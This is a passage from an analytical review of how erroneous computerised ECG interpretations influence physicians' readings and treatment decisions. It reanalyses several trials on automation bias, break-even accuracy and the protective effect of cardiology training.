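The percentages of correct readings and of agreements for the visible statements add up to 116%, so they cannot both be shares of all readings. A resident who agrees with a wrong statement is wrong, so no reading can count toward both.

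The agreement percentages, 67.7% with the statement and 34.6% without it, are almost certainly shares of the wrong readings. Goddard lists 180 readings in each condition, with 93 wrong when the statement was visible and 78 wrong when it was hidden. These counts match the published accuracy figures exactly. No whole number of readings out of 180 gives either agreement percentage, but 63 of 93 is 67.7% and 27 of 78 is 34.6%. About two thirds of the residents' errors therefore matched the statement when it was visible, and about a third matched it by coincidence when it was hidden.

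If that is right, one can reconstruct the whole result:

| Resident's reading | Statement hidden | Statement shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 102 | 87 | −15 |
| Same error as the statement | 27 | 63 | +36 |
| A different error | 51 | 30 | −21 |
| Total | 180 | 180 | |

Across all readings, right and wrong, the calculation becomes:

$$\text{sway} = \frac{63}{180} - \frac{27}{180} = 35\% - 15\% = 20 \text{ percentage points}.$$

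The 33.1-point figure overstates the sway because it leaves out the residents who read the ECG correctly. The ratio changes less, from about 2 to 2.3. A rough 95% interval for the sway is 11 to 29 points, but it should probably be a little wider because each resident supplied several readings.

The table also shows why accuracy fell so little. With the wrong statements printed, 36 more readings agreed with them, but the number of correct readings fell by only 15. The other 21 came from residents who would otherwise have made a different mistake, so an accuracy score doesn't reflect the statements' effect on their answers.

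If a resident mistakes a harmless irregularity for a slow heartbeat, she may do nothing, but if the printed interpretation persuades her to call it AF, she may prescribe an anticoagulant. An accuracy score treats these errors as equal, so the 8-point fall in accuracy probably understates how much the wrong statements mattered. The 20-point shift toward those statements, however, overstates how many additional mistakes they caused.

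The non-significant p-value doesn't show that accuracy was unaffected. The counts are compatible with anything from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 19. The trial was too small to measure a change of that size reliably, but large enough to detect the shift towards the statement's particular error.

The counts also suggest that residents who could read the tracing were harder to mislead. If all the movement was towards the statement, 21 of the 51 readings that would otherwise have contained a different error changed to agree with it (41%), but only 15 of the 102 that would have been correct did (15%). In total, 36 of the 153 readings that would have differed from the statement changed to agree with it, so $\gamma$ is 24%, less than half of what Hillson's data suggest. Of those 36, 15 would meet the stricter definition of over-reliance, which counts only people who start with the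 right answer. These are net figures, and some residents may have moved in other directions.

The difficulty of the ECGs alone cannot explain why residents in Tsai's trial made the software's mistakes. When they read without the software's statements, they were correct on 57% of the material that the software had got wrong and 53% of the material that it had got right, so the ECGs with wrong statements were no harder for them than the others.

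### Southern and Arnsten: the same reading, a different treatment

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, studied both how residents read an ECG and what they decided about the patient. They presented one case of chest pain to 105 internal medicine and emergency medicine residents at teaching conferences. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. The ECG carried a wrong computer statement in 56 of the handouts and no computer statement in the other 49. The investigators call the trial quasi-randomized, which means that they assigned residents to groups in a way that was close to random but not strictly random.

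*Article review* (2010), a blog summary of the trial, reproduces the statement "ST ELEVATION CONSIDER INFERIOR INJURY OR ACUTE INFARCT", followed by "ACUTE MI" (myocardial infarction) between rows of asterisks. The patient instead had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can also raise the ST segment. Her coronary arteries looked normal when physicians examined them through a catheter.

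The residents could read the electrocardiogram as diagnostic of ischaemia or infarction, non-diagnostic (the correct answer), or normal. They then chose between urgent revascularization (reopening or bypassing a blocked artery) and two levels of drug treatment, the lower of which was correct.

The two groups' readings did not differ significantly (p = 0.62), but their treatment recommendations did. Of the residents who saw the wrong statement, 17 of 56 (30%) recommended urgent revascularization, compared with 5 of 49 (10%) of the other residents (p = 0.01). The wrong statement therefore added about 20 recommendations per 100 residents for an invasive procedure that the patient didn't need. Acting on one of these recommendations would have been an error of commission.

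Nearly all of the increase in revascularization recommendations came from residents who chose a more aggressive treatment than their stated reading would suggest. The combined counts in Goddard's thesis imply that 28 of the 56 residents with the statement read the ECG as ischaemia or infarction, as did 20 of the 49 without it. These add up to the 48 residents that *Article review* reports. Among residents without the statement, a quarter of those who read ischaemia recommended revascularization. If the statement had changed only the readings, about a quarter of the 28 would have done so too, which is 7 residents, or 12.5% of the group, but 17 did.

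The statement changed the treatment but not the recorded reading, perhaps because a resident who already suspected ischaemia became surer of it when she saw "ACUTE MI". Physicians need to be fairly sure before they send someone for an invasive procedure. The reading may also have changed in a way the form could not record, since "ischaemia or infarct" was a single choice. A resident who moved from "probably some ischaemia" to "certainly an infarction" would have ticked the same box. Or she might have recorded her own opinion of the tracing but based the treatment on the computer's statement in case it was right. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

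Southern and Arnsten conclude that the statement affected decisions "in the absence of an effect on the actual interpretation of the ECG". That conclusion is too strong. Half of the residents given the statement read the ECG as showing ischaemia or infarction, compared with 41% of those not given it. This 9-point difference could easily be due to chance, but a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 28, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one Tsai found.

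The investigators also compared only the residents who had read ischaemia, and found that 54% of those shown the statement recommended revascularization, against 25% of those not shown it (p = 0.048). This result is more fragile than the main one, because the p-value would have been about 0.08 if one resident in the first group had chosen differently. The statement may also have influenced who read ischaemia, which would make the two subgroups no longer alike. The main comparison has neither weakness, and it is enough to support the investigators' more important point that a study of readings alone will underestimate the effect of wrong statements. Hillson's results concern diagnoses and Tsai's concern readings, so neither set shows how many physicians would have treated a patient differently.

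### Would physicians behave this way in a clinic?

All three trials were small. Goddard pooled them with a fourth experiment, in which nurses checked orders for children's drug infusions, and calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). For Hillson's trial she counted agreement with the wrong statement, but for Tsai's she counted every wrong reading, including those unrelated to the statement. For Southern and Arnsten's trial her totals of 112 and 98 are exactly twice the number of residents in each group, so she seems to have added readings and treatment decisions together as if they came from separate people. The 26% therefore does not measure how much wrong statements sway physicians reading ECGs. The effect was in the same direction in all the trials, but there were too few for her to test whether researchers had left studies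 with no effect unpublished.

Participants in these experiments had no patient in front of them. A physician in a clinic can ask another question, repeat the ECG, compare it with last year's or telephone a colleague, and any of these might expose a wrong statement. Some evidence suggests that written information about the patient makes only a modest difference to the reading itself. *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation* compared how well students and residents read ECGs with and without a case vignette. The vignettes improved accuracy a little overall and somewhat more among residents, but on rhythm problems the residents gained only 3 percentage points. Hillson's and Southern and Arnsten's participants already had a case description. A vignette cannot replace a second ECG or a blood test, though, and the treatment decisions in Southern and Arnsten's trial are the most open to this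 objection, because a resident could tick "urgent revascularization" on a handout without having to persuade a cardiologist to perform it.

It is harder to tell how the lack of real consequences biases the results. People may check less carefully when no one can come to harm. But they may also check more carefully at a teaching conference than at the end of a night shift, because at a conference they have few other duties and may suspect a trick.

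Wrong statements were more common in the experiments than in most clinics. Three of Hillson's ten vignettes had misleading statements, and Southern and Arnsten's only statement was wrong, whereas about one statement in fifty was inappropriate in the Japanese check-ups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that is open to a similar criticism. Twenty-seven radiologists saw 10 correct suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were 79.7% accurate when the suggestions were right and 19.8% accurate when they were wrong. The reviewers caution that these figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The difference also does not measure how much the wrong suggestions swayed readers, since it compares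 them with right suggestions instead of with none.

An experiment with an unrealistically high error rate could underestimate how much wrong statements influence physicians. A physician who notices several wrong statements in ten minutes has more reason to distrust the next one than a physician whose machine is nearly always right. Goddard's review found that people who monitor automated systems make more complacency errors when the system is highly but not perfectly reliable. Most of that research comes from outside medicine, and none of the three ECG trials varied the error rate.

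The error rate affects the number of patients involved much more directly, because sway is a rate per wrong statement and must be multiplied by the share of statements that are wrong. With Tsai's 20 points and a program that errs on 10% of ECGs, wrong statements would cause physicians to adopt the program's error on 2 extra ECGs in every 100. At the error rate in Hillson's vignettes, the number would be 6. Both calculations assume that sway stays the same as errors become rarer, which these trials do not establish.

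The choice of tracing may matter more than any of this. Hillson's three wrong statements, shown to the same physicians in the same session, produced sways of 34, 12 and 6 points. The investigators would have reported a large effect if they had used only the first statement, and probably none if they had used only the third. Southern and Arnsten name their single ECG as the limitation of their trial. Its ST elevation was real and misled 41% of the residents who read it without any help, so the computer's statement suggested an error that many residents would have made anyway. On a tracing that most residents find normal, the same "ACUTE MI" might have persuaded hardly anyone, or it might have persuaded more residents because far fewer would have made the error on their own.

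## Whether the statements help more than they mislead

The main argument for printing computer statements on ECGs is that physicians also make mistakes without them, and correct statements may prevent more mistakes than wrong ones cause. If most statements are right, right statements make physicians' readings more accurate, and statements save time, then physicians who see them will do better on average than physicians who don't, even though some statements mislead them.

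It is hard to dispute that most statements are right. Even in the Polish study, which found the highest error rate, about 61% of the statements contained no error. *Remote Analysis and Transmission System of Electrocardiogram in Prehospital Setting*, a study of ECGs that paramedics recorded in Kazakhstan, compared a device's analysis with specialists' readings and found it 93.3% accurate. Katoh and colleagues set out to collect inappropriate statements, yet they still describe the accuracy of current programs as high. But the device in Kazakhstan had a sensitivity of 83.8%, so it missed about one abnormality in six.

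### Do physicians read better with statements?

Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997), in *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, had 22 cardiologists read 80 ECGs each. The ECGs formed 40 clinically matched pairs, and one ECG in each pair came with a computer statement. With the statements, reading time fell by an average of 28%, and the cardiologists agreed significantly more with an expert benchmark without reporting more false positives.

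The two ECGs in each pair were different tracings, so no cardiologist could improve by remembering the first one. But the comparison depends on the paired ECGs being equally difficult, which the investigators tried to ensure by matching them and adjusting for other factors in a regression. The unchanged overall false-positive rate does not rule out harm, because wrong statements could have added false findings on some tracings while right ones removed them from others. Brailer and colleagues found that statements helped most on ECGs with many unambiguous diagnoses and less on doubtful tracings, where physicians most need a second opinion.

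Junior doctors benefited less clearly. *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation* (Goodacre, Webster and Morris, 2001) tested ten senior house officers, who are junior British hospital doctors, in an emergency department. Each read 25 ECGs with computer reports and 25 without, and two experienced clinicians supplied the reference reading. The reports did not significantly reduce the doctors' major errors. But with only 250 readings in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. For an error that occurs in a fifth of readings, chance alone makes the measured difference between the two conditions uncertain by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

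In an exploratory study, Baum, Wienkop and colleagues (2025) found that diagnostic support improved accuracy, whether given as a written diagnosis or as markings on the tracing.

The time saved could matter in a busy department. *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989) cites an estimate that a cardiologist needs an average of 97 seconds to interpret an ECG unaided. A 28% saving would be about 27 seconds per tracing, or 45 minutes over 100 tracings. The primary care physicians in Hillson's study saved a similar share. Grauer and colleagues also mention critics who said that checking every line of the printout slowed them down, but physicians who save time by skipping that check can miss errors.

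### Reading the same 30 ECGs twice

By far the largest study, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), also reports the largest benefit. Its 892 participants included 426 physicians, and the rest were medical students, nurses and other health workers. With computer statements, accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14.3 to 16.0) and reading time fell by 52 seconds per ECG. Physicians' accuracy rose by 13.2 points. Participants' confidence hardly changed, rising by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 2.

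The confidence interval is narrow because the study had many participants, but that doesn't correct for a weakness in the design. Everyone first read 30 ECGs without statements, each with a short clinical description, and then read the same 30 in a new order with statements. Some answers may have improved because people looked at the tracings again. Participants probably also read faster the second time, because they had already seen each tracing and description and had practised the task 30 times. The 15.1 points and the 52 seconds therefore combine the effect of the statements with the effect of a second reading.

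The investigators could have measured the effect of the second look by having a comparison group read the ECGs twice without statements. They could also have given half the participants the statements first, although those participants might then have remembered the printed diagnoses. Tsai's crossover trial avoided both problems by using different ECGs in the two conditions.

The much smaller study by Grauer and colleagues used the same order but recorded whether each change brought the answer closer to the computer's interpretation. Two primary care physicians interpreted 115 ECGs from patients admitted to a Florida hospital in early 1984, then reviewed their answers with the computer statements attached. They made 132 changes, of which 119 brought their answers closer to the computer's and 10 took them further away. The statements evidently caused most of the changes, because a second look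 alone should have moved the answers in many directions.

Of those 132 changes, 66 brought the physician closer to the experts, 22 took her further away, and 44 had an unclear effect. Only 14 changes were clinically important. The three-to-one ratio of improvements to deteriorations comes from two physicians with an interest in ECGs and one old program, so it's a rough guide at best. Grauer and colleagues also suspect that their physicians would have followed the computer more often if they had not already committed to an answer. Having physicians read ECGs first without the statements and then with them can therefore exaggerate the statements' effect, if physicians improve with practice, or understate it, if they stick to their first answers.

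The abstract of Kashou's study gives no separate result for ECGs with wrong statements, nor the number of wrong statements among the 30. These omissions matter more for the present question, because the 15-point average gain could have occurred if participants caught nearly every wrong statement, or if they accepted most of them but there were few.

The choice of ECGs could therefore have influenced the result, and the maker of the software had an interest in that result. According to the study's MEDLINE record, four of the 21 authors worked for GE HealthCare, and the lead author, Kashou, declared research funding from the company. Pedersen's *Computerized ECG interpretation software* identifies one of the four, Ian Rowlandson, as the company's chief scientist of diagnostic cardiology. *Take part in the EDUCATE Trial* (2022), apparently an invitation to the same project, mentions GE sponsorship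 and excludes practising and retired cardiologists and emergency physicians. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but it is a reason to want the results for wrong statements, and a replication by people without a stake in the software, before relying on the size of the benefit.

### How often a statement has to be right

Tsai's trial does report right and wrong statements separately. Residents' accuracy rose by 15.0 percentage points when the statement was right and fell by 8.4 when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of statements that are right, the statements raise average accuracy when

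$$15.0\,p > 8.4\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{8.4}{15.0 + 8.4} \approx 0.36.$$

By this calculation, a program helps more than it misleads if it is right more than about 36% of the time. A program that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 12.7 points on average, and one that is right 61% of the time, as in the Polish study, would raise it by about 6 points. In *The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, the proposals improved accuracy overall even though half of the single statements were deliberately wrong, a far higher error rate than that of the software physicians normally use. That overall result includes a phase in which the readers chose from four proposals, one of which was always correct.

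The 36% is only an illustration, because the figures behind it are very uncertain. If the loss were 19 points, which Tsai's counts do not rule out, and the gain were unchanged, the break-even point would be 56%. At the other end of the range, wrong statements did not reduce accuracy, so there was no break-even point.

The calculation also assumes that the gain and the loss don't depend on the program's error rate, but they probably would. Physicians would soon learn to ignore software that was wrong two times in three, and then its statements would have little effect, right or wrong. The size of the gain also depends on the reader. Tsai's residents had plenty of room to improve because they were correct only a little over half the time on their own, but a cardiologist who already reads 90% of tracings correctly can't gain 15 points.

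Accuracy also understates the harm, because it ignores readings in which the statement replaced one error with another. In Tsai's trial, wrong statements changed about 20 readings per 100. If all of those changes count as harm, the break-even point rises to 57%, though most programs would still exceed it.

### When some errors cost more than others

The more serious objection is that an average treats a missed infarction and a missed minor finding as equal. Suppose physicians read 1,000 ECGs, of which 900 carry a right statement and 100 a wrong one. On Tsai's figures, the right statements prevent 135 errors and the wrong ones cause about 8. Now suppose that a minor error costs 1 unit of harm and a serious one costs 20. The units are invented, but they show how the balance can turn:

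| Which errors are serious | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 8 | +127 |
| All those caused, none of those prevented | 135 | 168 | −33 |
| All those caused, a tenth of those prevented | 392 | 168 | +224 |

In the second row, the statements do more harm than good even though they improve average accuracy by nearly 13 points. The third row shows how easily this result reverses. If more than about 6% of the prevented errors are serious, the statements prevent more serious errors than they cause, so they do more good than harm no matter how heavily serious errors are weighted. The dispute therefore depends less on how bad a missed infarction is than on whether the software's mistakes occur mainly on dangerous tracings.

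The statements sometimes help more than they mislead. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* describes an earlier test on 200 ambulance ECGs, half of them showing a STEMI. The software recognised 58 of the 100 STEMIs and raised no false alarms. It was right on 79% of the tracings, well above any of the break-even points, but all 42 of its errors were missed STEMIs. These errors would not necessarily have reassured a physician, because the most common outputs on the missed cases were "data quality prohibits interpretation" and "abnormal ECG unconfirmed", both of which indicate that the physician needs to read the tracing herself.

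Grauer's study shows that physicians can recognize a dangerous tracing even when the software gets it wrong. Eight of the patients had a probable or definite acute infarction, and the program gave no strong indication of it in three. For a 53-year-old woman with an infarction in progress, it printed a list of possible causes that included drug effects and an electrolyte imbalance. The two primary care physicians overlooked none of the eight infarctions, although they sometimes expressed less certainty than the experts. But they read every tracing before they saw the program's interpretation, so the study can't show whether they would have been as alert if they had seen its vague answer first.

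Average accuracy also does not measure effects on treatment. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, the wrong statement changed treatment but did not significantly change the residents' readings. In the Swedish study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 91% of the program's positive calls were right, but 12 patients received anticoagulants they should not have had.

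Defenders of the statements can reply that correct statements also help physicians catch dangerous conditions. Kashou says in GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* that the statements greatly helped participants identify emergencies, including STEMI. If that is true, well over 6% of the errors they prevented could have been serious. But the claim is based on the same study, in which every participant had already seen the tracings once, and the article gives no figures for STEMI.

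Another reply is that most misreadings do patients little harm. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* found that adverse outcomes were infrequent when someone misread an ECG. Morrison and Swann (1990), in *Electrocardiograph interpretation by junior doctors*, compared emergency doctors' first diagnoses with a cardiologist's reports on 126 abnormal ECGs. The doctors were wrong on 19.8% of them but missed only two of the clinically significant abnormalities (4.4%). But if misreadings rarely hurt anyone, then most of the errors that correct statements prevent would have been harmless too, so this reply weakens the case for the statements as much as the case against them.

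Manufacturers also stress that nobody should use the statements alone. GE HealthCare's *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm* quotes a review that calls systematic overreading mandatory, and Kashou calls the software "a complementary tool". In *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation*, Chandra, then a medical director at GE HealthCare, expects clinicians who understand both ECGs and the software to spot discrepancies and resolve them without a second opinion. Hillson's and Tsai's participants were free to do that, but wrong statements still influenced many of them. Better training might help, but Kashou's published abstract doesn't report how often participants overruled a wrong statement, which is the figure that would support Chandra's expectation.

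The defenders have a stronger argument when they compare the statements with the realistic alternative, an unaided physician who also makes many mistakes. For readers like Tsai's residents, removing every statement would probably lower average accuracy, and the evidence doesn't show that it would prevent enough serious harm to make up for that.

A manufacturer can also withhold some statements and keep the rest, so the calculation is more useful when done separately for each kind of tracing. In the New York study of 2005, only about 25% of the rhythm statements for patients with pacemakers were right. Based on Tsai's figures, printing those statements would have lowered residents' accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. About 92% of the rhythm statements on tracings without pacemakers needed no revision, and printing them would have raised residents' accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

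## Whether cardiology training and experience protect

Hillson, Tsai, and Southern and Arnsten tested residents, family physicians and general internists. Cardiologists might have done better, and many writers assume that incorrect computer interpretations mainly mislead trainees and non-cardiologists. Bond, Novotny and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Automation bias in medicine* that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. If they are right, a cardiologist who overreads an ECG should catch many of the errors that a junior colleague has accepted.

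The claim that cardiology training protects physicians could mean two things. Cardiologists may make fewer mistakes of their own because they know more ECG patterns, or they may be less likely to give way when they disagree with the software. Suppose that 10 of 100 cardiologists and 40 of 100 residents would make a particular error unaided, and that the software then prints that error. If a third of those who disagree with the software give way, 40 cardiologists and 60 residents will accept the error. Fewer cardiologists accept it, although both groups are equally likely to give way when they disagree. More cardiologists than residents change their answers (30 against 20), because more of them started with a different answer from the software's.

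Cardiologists know more ECG patterns. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a meta-analysis with a median accuracy of 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists. But the same article cites a study in which most doctors, including many cardiologists, could not correctly identify a long QT interval.

### The Brno experiment

*The role of computerized diagnostic proposals*, published in 2017, describes an experiment at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Fifteen cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other fields, such as haematology and gastroenterology, each read the same 100 ECGs on paper in three phases, four weeks apart. In one of the first two phases, the ECGs carried no diagnostic statement. In the other, each ECG carried a single statement, which the fellow could confirm or replace. The investigators deliberately made half of these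 statements wrong. Half of the fellows began without statements and half began with them, which helped balance the effects of practice and memory. In the last phase, each ECG came with four statements.

Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct diagnosis for every ECG. The 100 ECGs included 11 that were normal, 12 with AF or atrial flutter and 8 with a paced rhythm. Twenty-three showed a life-threatening condition. The fellows had unlimited time but no patient history, and they did not learn their results until the experiment was over.

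Cardiology fellows accepted 30.7% of the wrong statements, and other fellows accepted 42.3%. For correct statements, the rates were 89.6% and 87.5%. The 11.6-point gap for wrong statements was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A rough 95% interval estimated from the p-value runs from 3 points in favor of the other fellows to 27 points in favor of the cardiology fellows, so the result is compatible with either no protection or considerable protection.

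Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell two kinds of item apart, offers a way to separate knowledge from inclination. If $H$ is the share of correct statements that a group accepted and $F$ the share of wrong ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0). A higher $d'$ means that the group was better at telling correct statements from wrong ones. A more negative $c$ means that it was readier to accept any statement, right or wrong.

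The cardiology fellows had a $d'$ of 1.76 and a $c$ of −0.38, compared with 1.34 and −0.48 for the other fellows. They were clearly better at telling correct statements from wrong ones but only slightly less inclined to accept statements. If the other fellows had kept their own $d'$ but had the cardiology fellows' $c$, they would have accepted about 38% of the wrong statements. By this calculation, knowledge explains roughly two thirds of the gap between the groups in accepting wrong statements. However, the calculation treats each group as a single average reader, and the gap may be partly chance.

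### What Bond's figures compare

Bond and colleagues reanalysed the 9,000 Brno readings and report that a wrong statement lowered accuracy by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and by 58.95% among the others. A conference talk on the same data, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, reports that cardiology fellows were correct on 84.86% of ECGs with a correct statement and 41.66% of those with a wrong one, so the drop is the difference in percentage points. The smaller drop among fellows looks like strong support for the common claim, but these figures do not compare wrong statements with no statement.

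The missing baseline is in an earlier paper by the same group. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *Data analysis of diagnostic accuracies in 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation*, reported in 2015 how 15 cardiology fellows and 14 other fellows read 100 ECGs without statements. These are apparently the readings from the phase without statements, minus one fellow. Combining the two sources gives:

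| Statement shown | Cardiology fellows correct | Other fellows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 35.9% |
| Correct | 84.9% (+36.0 points) | 86.4% (+50.5 points) |
| Wrong | 41.7% (−7.2 points) | 27.4% (−8.5 points) |

The combination seems sound because averaging the two groups in the table gives the same ratio as the 2017 paper. In that paper, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high without a statement as with a wrong one.

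In Bond's study, wrong statements reduced accuracy by about the same amount in both groups. The gap between accuracy with correct statements and accuracy with wrong ones was almost 16 points larger for non-cardiology fellows, but over 14 of those points arose because they gained more from correct statements. The difference is therefore weak evidence that non-cardiologists are easier to mislead. Kashou's study found a similar pattern, with gains that GE HealthCare puts at 10% for cardiology fellows and 19.9% for medical students.

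Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The baseline covers all 100 ECGs, but the wrong statements cover only half of them, so the losses would change if that half was unusually easy or hard. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of the correct statements but were scored as correct on only 84.9% of those ECGs, perhaps because the scorers classed some of these answers as "almost correct", a separate category. Accuracy also doesn't capture cases in which a reader who would have made a different error adopted the computer's error instead, which happened often in Tsai's trial. To measure how much the wrong statements influenced the fellows, we would need to know how often they made the same errors without seeing the statements, and the 2017 paper does not report this.

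The experiment provides even less evidence about senior cardiologists. The cardiology fellows averaged 36 months' experience, compared with 28 for the others, and read fewer than half of the ECGs fully correctly on their own. The investigators say they lacked the staff to repeat the study with consultants.

The share of wrong statements could also have widened the gap between the groups. Half of the statements were wrong, and cardiology fellows were better able to notice this. They may have become suspicious sooner than they would with a program that is usually right. If so, their training would protect them less in a clinic than it did in the experiment.

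### Confidence and trust

Knowledge would protect physicians better if they could tell when they didn't know enough. The Brno fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10, but these ratings were only weakly related to whether they were right. Without a statement, the rank correlation between confidence and the quality of the reading was 0.21 among both the cardiology fellows and the others. With wrong statements, it fell to 0.12 among the cardiology fellows and 0.15 among the others.

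Novotny and colleagues' scorers called a reading "dangerously incorrect" if its mistakes could lead to harmful treatment or leave an emergency untreated. Cardiology fellows made such mistakes in 10.2% of their unaided readings, compared with 16.3% for the others. But the cardiology fellows were more confident than the others both when they were right and when they were dangerously incorrect, so their certainty is not a reliable sign that a reading is safe.

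Wrong statements also lowered the confidence of fellows who still read the ECG correctly. When cardiology fellows read an ECG correctly, their average confidence was 8.40 if the statement was correct and 7.76 if it was wrong. Other fellows averaged 7.47 and 7.05. After rescaling the ratings to allow for fellows who always score high or low, Bond and colleagues found that a wrong statement affected the confidence of non-cardiology fellows more, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). They also tried to predict whether a reading was correct from the fellow's confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

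Trust in the software may depend more clearly on seniority. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena, Italy, to read 20 ECGs with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Both groups reported similar trust in such systems at the start, but by the end the residents' trust had risen significantly and was higher than the specialists'. The investigators had made the first five diagnoses correct, which may have contributed to the rise.

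The simulated AI was much more accurate than the readers were on average, so residents who came to rely on it more may have been right to do so. Their growing trust should not be taken as gullibility. Trust also doesn't fully determine behavior, since a specialist who distrusts a program can still accept its diagnosis when she has no better idea.

Reluctance to accept advice can also limit accuracy. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research in which experts tended to discount even advice that was better than their own judgement, while novices followed poor advice too readily. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which used heart ultrasound rather than ECGs, none of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's recommendation. Accuracy generally improved most in those who accepted it more,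 but only two improved significantly. The Brno cardiology fellows showed no sign of this reluctance, since they accepted slightly more of the correct statements than the other fellows.

### Cardiologists with and without the patient

*Accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation by cardiologists in the setting of incorrect computer analysis* (Anh, Krishnan and Bogun, 2006) examined ECGs from ordinary practice that software had wrongly labelled as AF. Fully trained cardiologists corrected 94% of the wrong statements if they were treating the patient and 72% if they overread the ECG without seeing the patient. Other physicians corrected 71%.

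| Wrong AF statements corrected | Treating the patient | Overreading without the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 94% | 72% |
| Other physicians | 71% | Not reported |

The table assumes that the other physicians were also treating their patients. Among treating physicians, cardiologists did 23 points better than the rest, as expected if specialist knowledge protects. But cardiologists who were not treating the patient did 22 points worse than those who were, and no better than the non-specialists, so training alone evidently does not explain the treating cardiologists' result. There are no figures for non-cardiologists reading unfamiliar patients' ECGs, so it is unclear whether the benefits of cardiology training and knowing the patient add up, or whether knowing the patient mainly helps physicians who know what to look for.

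A treating cardiologist may know that the patient has never had AF, and she can feel the pulse, find an older ECG or record a new one. She may also have to decide whether to start an anticoagulant, which is a good reason to check the ECG again. An overreader may have many ECGs to read from patients she doesn't know, and only have to decide whether to sign each interpretation.

The missing information is probably more than a sentence of history. *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation* tested 30 medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists on the same ten ECGs. A brief history that pointed to the correct diagnosis raised accuracy by 4% to 12%. The experiment did not include incorrect computer interpretations, so it doesn't show how well a history protects against them. But a gain of that size makes it doubtful that a line on the request form would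 close a 22-point gap.

Anh's comparison also has weaknesses. The ECGs were not randomly assigned to readers, and treating cardiologists may have received easier tracings. No group read the ECGs with the computer's statement hidden. Overreading cardiologists accepted 28% of the wrong statements, but they may have made some of those errors even without seeing the computer's statement.

Even so, the result casts doubt on overreading as a safeguard, because the overreading cardiologist often signs the final report. Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer interpretation errors*, a teaching page, advises emergency physicians to be sceptical of that report for this reason. If a non-cardiologist accepts 29% of wrong AF statements and an overreading cardiologist accepts 28%, about 8% would get past both if their errors were independent. If both made their errors on the same tracings, as many as 28%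 would.

### Years of experience at Cedars-Sinai

Chiu and colleagues also compared physicians by experience. Those with less than 15 years changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The paper describes an increasing trend, but the most experienced of these three groups changed far fewer reports, as a percentage, than the middle group and only slightly more than the least experienced.

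Edits are a poor measure of how well physicians resist wrong statements. The investigators counted every change to the text, so a physician who rewords correct statements scores the same as one who removes false diagnoses of infarction. A physician may also leave a report unchanged because it is correct.

Individual editing habits could account for much of the pattern. Eight of the 104 physicians reviewed 80,000 of the 159,630 ECGs, so the rate for a whole experience group may reflect the habits of two or three people. These eight deleted 76.0% of the program's pacemaker terms, while their colleagues deleted 51.3%. Without a reference reading, one can't tell whether the eight caught more errors or removed more correct statements.

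Editing could have fallen to 18.4% in 2023 because the software improved or because physicians accepted more of its errors. If physicians edit only to correct errors, they would edit 18.4% of ECGs if the program was wrong on 20% and they corrected 92% of its errors, or if it was wrong on 40% and they corrected 46%.

The study's table of software versions suggests that better software cannot fully explain the drop in edits. Version 22 of the program produced 88% of the sampled ECGs in 2015–16, when physicians edited 47.6% of reports. In 2019–20, version 22 still produced 65% of the ECGs, but physicians edited 21.7% of reports. The newer version 23 produced only 14% of the ECGs in that period. Even if physicians had edited none of those, they would have edited about 25% of the rest.

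Something besides the new version must therefore have roughly halved the edit rate between those two periods. Physicians may have become more willing to accept the computer's statements, the hospital may have changed its editing practices, or the mix of patients may have shifted. Chiu and colleagues also could not account for staff turnover. Eight people read half of the sample, so the departure of one who edited often could noticeably lower the hospital's rate.

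## Why wrong statements persuade and what changes in display can do

Training and experience only partly protect physicians from wrong statements, so researchers have also tried changing what the machine shows. Whether a change helps should depend on why wrong statements persuade physicians. The usual explanations are anchoring, the effort of checking, the program's reputation and the physician's own uncertainty, and each suggests a different remedy.

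### Why physicians agree with a wrong statement

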